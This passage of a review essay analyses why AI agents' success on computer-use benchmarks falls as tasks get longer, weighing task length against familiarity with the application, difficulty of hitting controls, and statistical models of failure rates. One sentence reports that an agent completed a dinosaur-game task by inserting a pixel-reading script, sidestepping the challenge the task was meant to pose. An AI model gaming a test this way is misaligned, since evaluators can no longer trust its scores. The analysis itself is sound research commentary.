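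Another benchmark, WorkArena++ (cited by Cristescu and colleagues), has 682 tasks in the business software ServiceNow. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 42.7% of the basic tasks, 3% of tasks that combine several basic ones with explicit instructions, and none of the tasks that also require looking up the procedure. People did well throughout, succeeding 93.9% of the time after brief training, so the longer tasks were not very hard for people who had been shown the software. Compounding could explain much of the agent's drop from 42.7% to 3%, since an agent that completes each basic task 42.7% of the time would complete four in a row about 3% of the time. The tasks that require looking up the procedure could have been a useful test of added difficulty, but the agent's success rate was already too low to fall much further.

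### Comparing tasks of the same kind

Comparing long and short tasks of the same kind leaves fewer other differences that could be mistaken for an effect of length. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful observational comparison of this kind, although its tasks don't involve operating a computer. An AI assistant sees through a person's smart glasses and guides them through tasks such as putting away chemicals in a laboratory. A second model plays the person and acts in a simulated building. The assistant succeeds only if every required object ends up in the right state.

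The benchmark has 120 tasks in six families of 20, and some families are much harder than others. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the 12 models tested, succeeded on 85% of the tasks that involve making a decision, such as choosing between two suppliers, but on only 20% of those that involve guiding someone through a procedure. Many decision tasks depend on a single judgement, while guidance requires keeping track of progress. If guidance tasks were also longer, success would fall with length across all 120 tasks even if length made no difference within either family.

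To avoid this, Wang and colleagues measured each task's length relative to others in its family. They took the number of actions in the best available reference solution, *B*, and calculated

relative length = (*B* − shortest *B* in family) / (longest *B* in family − shortest *B* in family)

Relative length therefore ranges from 0 for the shortest task in each family to 1 for the longest. If the solutions in a family range from 10 to 50 actions, a task that takes 30 actions has a relative length of 0.5.

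The researchers then averaged the results of eight models on each task and fitted a straight line relating success to relative length, with a separate starting level for each family. The longest tasks had a success rate 43.1 percentage points lower than the shortest, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 58.1 points. When they shuffled the data, fewer than 1 in 10,000 shuffles produced such a steep decline. They kept all eight results for a task together during these tests, treating the data as 120 tasks rather than 960 independent runs.

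The decline appeared in all six families, though it was not statistically significant in every one. Of the 48 curves fitted separately for each model in each family, 45 sloped downwards. Differences between families can't explain this pattern, nor can differences between models, because every model attempted every task. Measuring task length from reference solutions also prevents failed runs from making tasks look longer than they are.

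Short and long tasks within the same family can still differ in other ways. One task in the "finding" family asks the assistant to remember where a bottle of sesame oil was left. Another involves two squeegees that the user stored in a lidded box inside a cabinet, with a similar squeegee elsewhere as a distraction. The second task probably needs more actions, because someone has to open the cabinet, open the box and take out both squeegees. It also gives the assistant more to remember and more ways to pick the wrong object. Anyone comparing the two tasks by length would attribute the effects of all these differences to length.

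For this reason, Wang and colleagues describe the result as an association and do not claim that length causes failure. They note that longer tasks may also require more searching, more handling of objects, more changes of state or stricter safety rules. They also reconstructed some task lengths from saved runs, and call the result provisional.

Because length is relative, the 43.1 points describe the difference between a family's shortest and longest tasks, which might be 5 actions apart in one family and 50 in another. So we can't convert the result into a risk per action or use it to predict how an agent would do on a task of a given length. A single very long task would also push the relative lengths of the other tasks in its family towards zero, making them look more alike than they are.

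Two further experiments by Wang and colleagues help to show what makes the long tasks hard. In the first, they let the assistant keep written notes throughout the task. Success rose by 5 to 15 percentage points on finding objects and preventing mistakes. On guidance, it rose by 5 points for one model, fell by 5 for another and stayed the same for the third. On planning, it fell by 5 for two of the three. A change of 5 points is only one task, so the notes may have made no difference to guidance or planning. The researchers describe these two categories as long-horizon, so notes should have helped with them if forgetting caused most failures on long tasks.

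In the second experiment, each recorded task stopped just before the assistant had to respond, and the model answered a single question about what to do. This removed most of the length while keeping the same scenes and goals. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 45% of the guidance questions correctly but succeeded on only 20% of the full guidance tasks. For planning, the figures were 65% and 25%. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from having to carry a task through to the end. But the model got more than half of the guidance questions wrong even when it had to give only one answer, although some of those questions may not have included enough evidence to answer. On decision tasks, it did better in the full version (85%) than on the single questions (70%), perhaps because it could look around, check the result and correct a mistake.

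## How much depends on whether the agent knows the application?

Agents may succeed less often on longer tasks simply because they know the software less well. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks in software it knows and 40% in software it doesn't, regardless of task length. If it knows the software in nine out of ten short tasks but only three out of ten long ones, it will complete 76% of the short tasks and 52% of the long ones. A benchmark could easily have this mix, because long professional workflows often take place in specialised programs that few people use or write about.

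Unfamiliarity also makes runs longer. An agent that doesn't know which menu holds a setting will open several, and each wrong one adds to its realised step count. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple applications whose appearance and text they could change without changing how the programs work. They tested agents on fifteen short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. The average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version of the applications. Another, UI-TARS, got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often with a dark theme as in other versions, although the theme presumably didn't change the shortest solution. These changes test more than familiarity, though, because a dark theme can lower contrast and some versions contained text meant to mislead the agent.

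### The same task in a different application

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) moves tasks between applications that do the same job. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, extends AndroidWorld, a set of Android tasks on which developers have tuned several agents. It has 100 task templates in ten categories, such as calendars, contacts and maps. Each template runs in the application that AndroidWorld uses for that category and in several others. With 11 original and 41 new applications, this gives 520 template-application pairs.

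The instruction, starting state, success condition and step limit stay the same when the application changes. If the task is to set an alarm for 6 p.m., the agent succeeds if an alarm is enabled for that time, whichever clock application it used. Tran and colleagues wrote a script to check the final state for each pair of task and application. They kept a pair only if a person could complete the task with the same six basic operations as the agent, such as tapping, swiping and typing.

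Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the original applications and 27.3% in the new ones, with every application weighted equally. The confidence interval for the drop is 9.1 to 14.1 percentage points. Two other systems paired a large model for planning with a smaller one for finding controls. Including them raises the averages to 43.6% and 31.4%, but the gap stays about the same.

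All 13 systems did worse in the new applications, but some lost much more than others. On tasks taken from AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.1% to 52.1% and UI Voyager-4B from 53.9% to 28.6%, while Qwen3-VL-8B fell only from 20.7% to 17.7%. A weak agent has fewer successes to lose, but Qwen also lost a smaller share of them, 14% compared with 36% for Gemini and 47% for UI Voyager. The study includes none of the models released in autumn 2026, which may lose less.

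UI Voyager may have learned particular tasks rather than whole applications. In the original applications, it completed 53.9% of the tasks taken from AndroidWorld but only 23.2% of the newly written ones. Ten of the other 12 systems did about as well or better on the new tasks.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked a plan. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task from the instruction, without seeing the application, and gave the list to five agents. The success rate rose from 37.8% to 40.9% in five categories and fell from 18.3% to 14.8% in the other five. Across all 5,165 pairs of runs, the sub-goals turned 402 failures into successes and 431 successes into failures, so they made almost no difference on average.

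Sub-goals didn't consistently affect the gap between original and new applications either. In the categories where sub-goals helped, the gap grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points, but the change could be due to chance. In the others, sub-goals did more harm in the original applications than in the new ones, so the gap shrank. One explanation is that agents already know what they need to achieve but don't know how a particular application works.

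More specific help seems to work better. *Beyond Training* (2025) gave four agents reusable notes on how to carry out AndroidWorld tasks, and all four improved. For general-purpose models, notes on individual interface operations were more useful than high-level ones. But the system stored 116 sets of notes for 116 tasks, so the notes may have contained much of each solution.

### Less familiar, longer or harder?

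The same goal can take more actions in one application than in another. Creating a repeating event, for example, might take one screen in one calendar and three in another. If the new applications require more actions, agents will do worse in them even if they know them as well as the old ones. Under the formula *p*ⁿ, a fall in success rate from 38.7% to 27.3% requires only about 37% more actions, such as 11 instead of 8. Because the step limit stays the same, agents would also be more likely to run out of steps.

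Tran and colleagues acknowledge that workflow length may differ between applications, but they don't report the figures needed to check. They assessed each application's navigation depth when choosing which to include, but they don't relate it to success, and they give no action counts for the 520 pairs. Since a person had to be able to complete every pair, recording that person's actions would have provided a reference count for each.

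The differences between agents are some evidence that extra actions don't fully explain the losses. Every agent faced the same tasks in the same applications, so the number of required actions must have grown by the same factor for all of them. But under the formula, that factor would have to be about 3.1 to explain Gemini's loss on the AndroidWorld tasks, and only 1.1 to explain Qwen3-VL-8B's. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a weak agent may complete only tasks that are trivial in any application.

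A new application could also be harder for everyone, for example because its labels are confusing. Success varies widely across the ten contacts tasks. The table averages the results of all 13 systems.

| Contacts application | Success |
|---|---|
| Google Contacts (original) | 70% |
| Simple Contacts Pro SE | 49% |
| Fossify Contacts | 33% |
| Right Contact | 27% |
| Connect You | 14% |

Scores on the best and worst of the four new contacts applications are 35 points apart, about three times the average gap between original and new applications. If agents are about equally unfamiliar with all four, something other than familiarity must explain most of that spread. The contacts category isn't unusual, since a given agent's scores across new applications typically have a standard deviation between 20 and 37 points. Some new applications are easier than the original. On the ten calendar tasks,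 the 13 systems averaged 37% in Fossify Calendar and 32% in Simple Calendar Pro, the application from AndroidWorld.

"New" also means only that AndroidWorld doesn't use the application for that category. An agent may still have seen it in training, and Tran and colleagues note that the training exposure of most of these agents is unknown. The 11.4-point gap is therefore between two sets of applications that may differ in familiarity, length and difficulty, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

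Two AI models sorted the same 4,525 failed runs into six categories of cause, such as planning errors and errors in locating controls, but chose the same category for only 25.9% of them. Their labels therefore don't settle how much depends on whether the agent knows the application.

### Practice in the same application

A better way to isolate familiarity is to keep the applications and test tasks the same and change what the agent has practised. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for succeeding at AndroidWorld tasks, then tested it on three kinds of unseen task. They kept the average difficulty of the training and test tasks almost equal.

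| Test tasks | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Practised tasks with new details, such as different names | 26.1 points |
| New tasks in practised applications | 15.7 points |
| Tasks in applications the agent had not practised | 8.3 points |

The number of actions a task requires can't explain these gains, since training doesn't change it. The gains are harder to compare with each other, because each row uses its own training and test tasks. Still, the pattern fits the idea that much of what an agent learns is specific to an application, or even to a task within it.

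Gu and colleagues then let the agent practise in the five applications it had not seen. Eight practice tasks per application raised its success rate from 27.1% to 37.5% on 48 test tasks. But the test tasks were variants of the practice tasks, so the agent may have learned how to do those tasks without learning much else about the applications.

*CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by using different types of task for practice and testing. The agent practised 60 types of task in 13 unfamiliar applications, writing notes on what worked and updating some of its parameters. Its success rate on 35 other types of task in the same applications rose from 38.6% to 52.9%. Under the formula *p*ⁿ, cutting a third of the steps from every task would raise success by about as much, but here the test tasks stayed the same.

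Most of that gain came from kinds of application the agent already knew. Success rose from 47.2% to 70.4% in the six of the 13 applications that belonged to a category from its earlier training. In the other seven it rose from 29.4% to 34.3%, a difference of only two or three runs out of about 50. Notes from similar applications raised success in the first six to 56.5% without any practice in the new ones. An agent that has learned one calendar application therefore seems to know partly how to use another, so we can't simply sort applications into familiar and unfamiliar ones.

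Guo and colleagues don't include an agent that practised for as long in other applications, so some of the improvement could be in general skill. Broader experience seems to help. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) kept training data fixed at about 2,000 recorded runs and found that agents did better on AndroidWorld, which was not part of the training, when those runs covered a wider range of environments.

### Giving the agent the manual

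Researchers can also change what an agent knows by giving it instructions. *DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 817 tasks based on the official documentation of 20 desktop programs, including the programming tool PyCharm and the 3D design program Blender. It measures each task's length by the number of instructions needed to complete it. One instruction can take many actions. In a task for the game engine Godot, a single instruction covers setting a label's text, alignment, font, size and position.

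Liu and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With the documentation, most models passed nearly all the one-instruction tasks, but without it they often passed almost none. On tasks with more than four instructions, almost all the models failed nearly every time, even with the documentation. This seems to suggest that knowledge determines success on the shortest tasks, while something else limits agents on longer ones.

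That contrast is much less impressive in the overall results. The table shows the share of all tasks each model completed without documentation and with the correct document.

| Model | No document | Correct document |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 16.70% | 17.98% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 10.18% | 12.04% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.27% | 5.81% |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 4.25% | 4.83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.01% | 4.44% |
| Aguvis-7B | 1.91% | 2.10% |

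Four of the six models gained less than 0.6 points, or fewer than five of the 817 tasks. If documents turned almost every failure on one-instruction tasks into a success, there can't be many more than five such tasks, unless the documents also made models fail tasks they would otherwise have completed. The large difference on one-instruction tasks is therefore probably based on only a few examples.

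Success rates also did not fall steadily with task length for every model. When the models had to search for the documentation themselves, UI-TARS completed 30.9% of tasks with up to four instructions, 17.3% of those with five to seven, and 13.1% of those with eight or more. But three of the other models did slightly better on the longest group than on the middle one, even though tasks in the longest group have about twice as many instructions on average.

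When agents fail long tasks even with the manual available, length may not be the reason. A manual gives the command to use, but the agent still has to find it on the screen and recognise whether it worked. Longer tasks also come disproportionately from certain programs. Tasks average 5.2 instructions in Blender and 12.2 in the monitoring program Grafana. Prompts for the hardest tasks are also about two and a half times as long as those for the easiest, and Liu and colleagues suggest that long documents may distract some of these small models. A larger model might use the documentation better, or already know its contents.

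### What the person knows and what the agent knows

Researchers can time people who use the software every day instead of newcomers. This excludes the time spent learning the software from human completion times, but it doesn't change what the agent knows.

A task in a popular spreadsheet program and another in a hospital's own booking system might each take an experienced member of staff 10 minutes and 30 actions. An agent may have learned about the spreadsheet program from thousands of web pages but never have encountered the booking system. It would probably fail more often on the booking task, even though the two tasks are equally long by both human time and reference action count.

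Timing newcomers instead of experienced users mixes unfamiliarity with an application into the measure of task length. If a newcomer needs 12 minutes for a spreadsheet task and 40 for a booking task, those times predict that the agent will do worse on the booking task. But when success is plotted against length, the effect of the agent's unfamiliarity with the booking system will then appear as an effect of length. With experienced users' times, the same unfamiliarity makes success differ between tasks of equal length. It can still make the curve steeper if the less familiar applications also tend to have longer tasks.

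The agent can also know the application better than the person being timed, as when METR's contractors had to learn tools that the agents already knew. A newcomer's time then makes the task look longer than it is for the agent.

Agents also differ from one another in ways that human completion times can't measure. On seven calendar tasks from AndroidWorld, MAI-UI-8B succeeded in 4.8% of its runs in Simple Calendar Pro and 71.4% in Fossify Calendar. UI-Venus-7B did better in Simple Calendar Pro, with 61.9% compared with 42.9%. These differences may not all come from familiarity, but a person's times in the two applications could correctly predict which one is easier for at most one of these agents. To adjust for what each agent knows, researchers would need to know which applications it encountered in training, and for most agents they don't.

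## How much depends on how hard the controls are to find and hit?

An agent can know which button to press and still miss it. The difficulty of hitting a control barely shows in human completion times and doesn't show in action counts. If a benchmark's longer tasks also have smaller or more crowded controls, agents' missed clicks will look like an effect of task length.

### What makes a control hard to hit

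The most obvious factor is size. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,581 high-resolution screenshots, mostly from professional software. People with at least five years' experience of each program captured their own screens while working, drew a box around one control and wrote an instruction for it. A model receives the whole screenshot and the instruction, and scores a point if it picks a location inside the box. The average target covers 0.07% of the screen, compared with 2.01% in the earlier ScreenSpot test, so it is about a fifth as wide and as tall relative to the image. Li and colleagues compared four models on targets of different sizes, and all four were less accurate on smaller targets.

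The best model scored 18.9% on this test when it came out. In results that OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.9%.

Crowded screens are also hard. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest where a control was likely to be, then showed a smaller model, OS-Atlas-7B, only those parts of the screen. Its score rose from 18.9% to 48.1% on the same targets. Cropping also makes a target larger relative to the image, so size and crowding both contributed to the original difficulty.

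Some controls have no text label, so the agent has to know what a symbol means. Early results for OS-Atlas-7B suggest that this accounts for only part of the difficulty.

| Program | Targets | Share with a text label | Share OS-Atlas-7B found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EViews (statistics) | 50 | 86% | 54% |
| Word | 84 | 82% | 44% |
| Stata (statistics) | 49 | 16% | 12% |
| SolidWorks (3D design) | 77 | 82% | 4% |
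| AutoCAD (technical drawing) | 34 | 79% | 3% |

The model did much better in EViews than in Stata, where most targets are unlabelled icons. It found almost none of the targets in SolidWorks or AutoCAD, although most targets there have labels. Current models are far more accurate, but they may still do worse in design software than in Word.

A drag counts as one action, but the agent must hit two points accurately instead of one. An agent that hits each point 95% of the time completes about 90% of its drags. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test on Mac desktops, found that agents often miss small switches and that all of them struggle with the time picker in the Clock app. The most widespread failure in the test was text that never reached the intended field. A missed click can cause this and waste the typing that follows, but other cases were not caused by poor aim. In one case, GPT-5.4 garbled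 a table title because a keyboard shortcut had failed to select the old text.

A control can become harder to find without the task getting any longer. Xie and colleagues took 28 OSWorld tasks on which GPT-4V, a 2023 model, had a relatively high success rate of 50.79%. When they moved the application's window, shrank it, or cluttered the screen with other programs, success fell by 60% to 80%. Shrinking and cluttering may require an extra click to restore the window, but moving it doesn't. GPT-4V chose controls by number in this experiment instead of giving coordinates, so poor aim can't explain the drop.

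### One hard click can outweigh twenty easy ones

Every additional click is another chance to miss, so grounding errors make longer tasks fail more often even if all controls are equally easy to hit. But a single hard control can lower the success rate more than many additional easy ones, for example when clicks succeed independently and one miss ruins the task.

| Task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
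| 20 clicks, each 99% reliable | 82% |
| 40 clicks, each 99% reliable | 67% |
| 20 clicks, 19 of them 99% reliable and one 50% reliable | 41% |

The third task is half as long as the second but much harder. A reference action count would wrongly rank the second as harder, and human completion time probably would too.

The ranking can change if the agent notices a miss and tries again. With three independent attempts at the hard target, its chance of hitting the target rises from 50% to 87.5%, and its chance of completing the third task rises to 72%, slightly higher than for the 40-click task. But misses are often not independent, as with the agent that kept failing to select Bing, and more attempts help little if the agent misreads the screen the same way each time.

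Both outcomes occur in *MatToolBench* (2026), a test that uses materials science software. Among the inspected runs in which the model Doubao-seed-1-8 used the screen, about 30% contained at least one grounding error. The agent recovered in half of these runs but not in the rest. In one run, it had to display two spectra side by side in a program whose toolbars contain many similar icons. By step 40, repeated misclicks had opened 19 data grids, and the agent ran out of steps without selecting both spectra.

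### Where errors fall within a task

In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) found that failures peaked sharply at certain stages of a task. If every step carried the same risk, failures would be spread fairly evenly. They created ten simulated users and filled ten phone apps with content such as posts, songs and chats to match each user's interests. They wrote three task templates per app, such as opening a particular post or replying to a message. Each template had four versions, because the target could be common to all users or personal, and the instruction could name it exactly or describe it indirectly. This gave 1,200 tasks, on which six openly available models had an average success rate of 50.0%.

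Park and colleagues divided each template into one to six stages and measured how often agents failed at a stage once they had reached it. In one task on the video site Bilibili, the agent has to open the page of accounts the user follows, switch to the video tab, open a particular video and like it. Agents that reached the stage of choosing the video always failed there. The failure rate was 94% at the first stage of a task in a reading app. It was 90% at the only stage of a task that involves opening a scheduled meeting, which makes one of the shortest tasks in the study also one of the hardest.

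The rates at later stages include only the runs that got that far. Many agents had already failed to switch to the video tab, so the 100% may come from a small number of runs. Personal content also didn't cause every peak, since the video tab is the same for all users. On average, though, the agents completed about 80% of the stages they reached when the screen was the same for everyone, and 68% when it showed content specific to the user.

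When some stages are riskier than others, a model in which all steps are equally risky has two problems. One is that using the average reliability per step overstates the agent's chance of success. In the 20-click task with one hard target, the average is 96.6% per click. If every click were that reliable, the agent would succeed about 50% of the time, but its actual chance is 41%.

The other problem arises when researchers use short tasks to predict success on long ones. Suppose half of a benchmark's 20-click tasks contain one hard target that agents hit 50% of the time, and agents make every other click correctly 99% of the time. They will complete about 62% of these tasks. Someone who assumed every click was equally reliable would predict about 38% success on 40-click tasks. But if the longer tasks add only easy clicks, and half of them still contain one hard target, agents will complete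 about 50%. If the longer tasks instead contain several hard targets each, success could fall much faster than predicted.

In many of the failures that Park and colleagues examined, the agent chose the wrong item rather than misclicking. One agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling down to the right one. Another could see the right video in a list but opened a different one. Both agents clicked where they meant to, so better aim would not have helped.

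Indirect instructions make the target harder to find without making the task longer. An exact instruction might give a post's title, while an indirect one might call it "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". The target and the starting screen are the same in both cases, so the shortest solution is too. Agents completed 59.3% of the tasks with exact instructions but only 40.7% of those with indirect ones. Some of that gap is intrinsic difficulty, because the agent has to work out which post fits the description, but none of it comes from extra required taps.

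### Clicking where the button used to be

Screens can also change between an agent's screenshot and its click. In one task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, a user wants to book a suite at Le Meurice, a hotel in Paris. An advertisement with a countdown drifts around the search results, and the agent has to close it before choosing the hotel. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks there, but by then the advertisement has moved. In three consecutive screenshots from one run, the advertisement is still open and appears in a different place each time.

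Yuan and colleagues call such clicks stale. The agent has understood the page and chosen the right button, but the coordinates it uses are out of date. Thinking harder about the screenshot doesn't help, and if that takes longer, the button has more time to move. Agents that make several clicks from one screenshot run a similar risk, because the screenshot is older by each successive click.

The problem can be overcome, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as inherent to agents that work from separate screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the same advertisement and went on to the booking page. GPT-5.5 completed three of the benchmark's six tasks with continuously changing screens, compared with 13% of tasks overall. But in at least one of those three, which asked for a certain score in Chrome's dinosaur game, it avoided the difficulty by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed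 the keys. Six tasks are also too few to show how good any model is at timing its clicks.

### Did three-quarters of failures come from inaccurate clicks?

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed OSWorld attempts by agents based on GPT-4V and found that more than 75% contained inaccurate mouse clicks. METR cited this finding when it tried to explain why time horizons for computer use were so short, but it described the failures as due to inaccurate clicks, and only its footnote gives the original claim. An agent can misclick, recover and then fail for another reason, or it can misclick while looking in the wrong menu. For example, one agent asked to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP didn't know which menu to use and tried them at random until it ran out of steps.

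Some failures came from bad clicks. Xie and colleagues describe agents that missed, adjusted and missed again until they ran out of steps, and others that accidentally opened an unrelated program and couldn't get back. But if misclicks had been the only obstacle in 75% of GPT-4V's failures, accurate coordinates would have raised its success rate from 5.26% to about 76%. With an accessibility tree, which lists the controls and their exact positions, its success rate rose to only 12.17%. The comparison is imperfect because the tree was long and incomplete, and the 550 failures came from several kinds of input. Still, the difference between 12% and 76% is hard to explain unless most of the attempts with misclicks also had other problems.

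The figure is also out of date for leading agents. Claude Fable 5 achieved its 86.0% on the corrected version of OSWorld without an accessibility tree, according to Yutori's leaderboard. It must therefore click accurately enough on most tasks, although the score doesn't show what causes the remaining failures. On OSWorld 2.0, Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they lose track of requirements, miss new information and don't check their work, rather than because they can't operate the controls. Weaker agents still have trouble clicking, as the runs in *MatToolBench* show.

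### Ways to control for grounding

A simple way to partly correct for target size would be to record the smallest target in each task's reference solution and compare only tasks whose smallest targets are similar in size. This would not correct for crowding, missing labels or movement. The smallest target would also depend on the route the reference solution takes, since a keyboard shortcut can replace a click on a tiny icon.

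Matching tasks by their smallest target would also remove some of the effect of length itself, because longer tasks have more targets and so are more likely to include a tiny one. If one control in twenty is tiny, a 5-click task has a 23% chance of including at least one, and a 40-click task has an 87% chance, even though its clicks are no harder on average. Recording the size of every target would be better, because researchers could then check whether the typical click gets harder as tasks get longer.

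Another test would be to supply the correct coordinates. The agent would name a control, and the test software would click on it. This would remove aiming errors. If the software looked up the position at the moment of the click, it would also prevent misses caused by the control moving after the agent last saw the screen. The agent would still have to choose the right control, so an agent that picked the wrong post would fail as before.

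The closest existing test comes from Xie and colleagues, who drew a numbered box around each control so that models could give a number instead of coordinates. Success rates rose from 5.26% to 11.77% for GPT-4V and from 2.42% to 6.72% for Claude 3 Opus, but fell slightly for GPT-4o and from 5.80% to 1.06% for Gemini Pro. Xie and colleagues suspect that the boxes clutter dense screens such as spreadsheets. Some actions also require an exact point that a box can't specify. The models received the controls' names along with the numbers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing the need to aim.

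Evaluators can also give agents an accessibility tree, so the agents don't have to find a button by eye or guess what an icon means. But some programs don't provide a usable tree. The table shows how GPT-4V did on different kinds of OSWorld task with each form of help.

| Kind of task | Screenshot only | With accessibility tree | With numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 12.50% | 16.66% | 8.33% |
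| Office software | 1.86% | 6.99% | 8.55% |
| Browser, email and video | 7.58% | 24.50% | 22.84% |
| Programming and image editing | 4.08% | 18.37% | 14.28% |
| Several applications | 6.04% | 4.64% | 6.57% |

Neither form of help with grounding made much difference on tasks with several applications, which are generally longer than the others. GPT-4V completed about six of these 101 tasks with screenshots alone, five with the tree and seven with numbered boxes. Its success rate on most single-application tasks at least tripled, so the gap between the two groups widened when grounding became easier. If missed clicks were the main reason agents fail on longer tasks, those tasks should have benefited most, because they involve more clicks.

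Something other than grounding must have prevented GPT-4V from completing most tasks that involved several applications. The 15-step limit may be part of the reason. A stronger agent with more steps might benefit more from help with grounding. Yutori's leaderboard records which agents had an accessibility tree, but those agents differ in many other ways, so comparing their scores wouldn't show what the tree contributed. Measuring its contribution would require running the same current model on the same tasks with and without the tree, and reporting the results separately for short and long tasks.

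## Can statistics separate length from difficulty in benchmark results?

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 10-step tasks, 60% of 20-step tasks and 30% of 40-step tasks. Under the formula *p*ⁿ, its average success rates per step are 97.8%, 97.5% and 97.0%, so steps in the longer tasks are more likely to fail on average. This could be because the agent becomes less reliable as a run goes on, with a success rate of 97.8% on each of the first ten steps of any task, 97.2% on each of the next ten and 96.6% on each of the twenty after that. It could also be because the longer tasks consist of harder steps, even if the agent is equally reliable from start to finish.

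Both cases give the same success rates for whole tasks, but they differ in how many runs are still free of errors partway through a long task. Ten steps into a 40-step task, that share would be 80% in the first case and 74% in the second. We can't determine which figure is right from a benchmark that records only whether each task was completed.

### A constant risk of failure per minute

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results on software tasks, in which each minute a task would take a human carries the same risk of failure. An agent's success rate then halves every time a task gets longer by a fixed amount, its half-life. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute.

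The half-life model is the formula *p*ⁿ with minutes of human time in place of steps. It predicts the same chance of success for an hour's work whether we describe it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row. It has one number to estimate for each agent, whereas METR's curve has two, and Ord judged that it fitted about as well. It also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%.

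The model did not fit people's results. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes. But combining people of different ability, each with a constant failure rate, could produce the same result. According to a footnote, combining tasks of different difficulty could have the same effect on agents' results.

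Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull curve, in which success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)*ᵏ*). Here *t* is human time, *s* sets the time scale and *k* describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated that *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the constant-rate model and conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents' failure rates fall during a task.

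The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Each fit better for seven of the 14 models Hamilton compared. The table shows the three curves' predictions for an agent with a 60-minute horizon.

| Human time | Constant rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve, *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
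| 16 hours | Under 0.01% | 3% | 8% |

The last two curves are close together between 15 minutes and 4 hours and differ more at the extremes, where measuring success rates accurately takes a lot of data. A few failures on very easy tasks can also change the whole fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6's results were altered so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without the occasional failures on short tasks.

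### Mixed tasks can imitate a falling failure rate

If the failure rate fell during a task, an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't establish such a fall, because the tasks differ. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task.

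| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 50% | Under 0.01% | 25% |

Between 15 minutes and an hour, the overall success rate drops quickly because the agent stops completing the hard tasks. At two hours, nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks, and its chance of completing those falls only slightly with each additional minute. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the risk of failure per quarter of an hour falls from 27% at the start to about 4% after two hours.

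Zhao proves a general version of this result. METR's curve can be written as

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon. If tasks differ in difficulty but follow Weibull curves with the same *k*, the right mixture of tasks can produce this curve for any *k* that is at least β. For an agent with METR's typical slope, β is about 0.87. The failure rate within each task could therefore fall slightly, stay constant or rise, and the overall curve would be exactly the same. Timing more tasks of the same kind would not help. For the same reason, a fitted Weibull value of 0.6 shows only that *k* is at least 0.6 within each task, so it does not support Ord's revised conclusion.

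The exponent β and METR's slope *b* both describe how steeply success falls, but *b* is measured per doubling of human time, so β = *b*/ln 2, or about 1.44 times *b*. The two are easy to confuse because METR's note on modelling assumptions uses natural logarithms, which makes the slope in that note equal to β.

We can check which version of the slope a publication uses by comparing its 50% and 80% horizons, since the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. If *b* is 0.6, the 80% horizon of the agent in the first table is about 12 minutes. Using 0.6 as β would give 6 minutes. Mistaking *b* for β could also change the conclusion about failure rates. A slope of 0.8 per doubling corresponds to a β of about 1.15, which under Zhao's assumptions means that the failure rate must rise within tasks. Someone who took β to be 0.8 would think that the failure rate could also be constant or falling.

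### What repeated runs of the same task can show

Running an agent several times on each task helps show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on each task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, two runs will both succeed 50% of the time.

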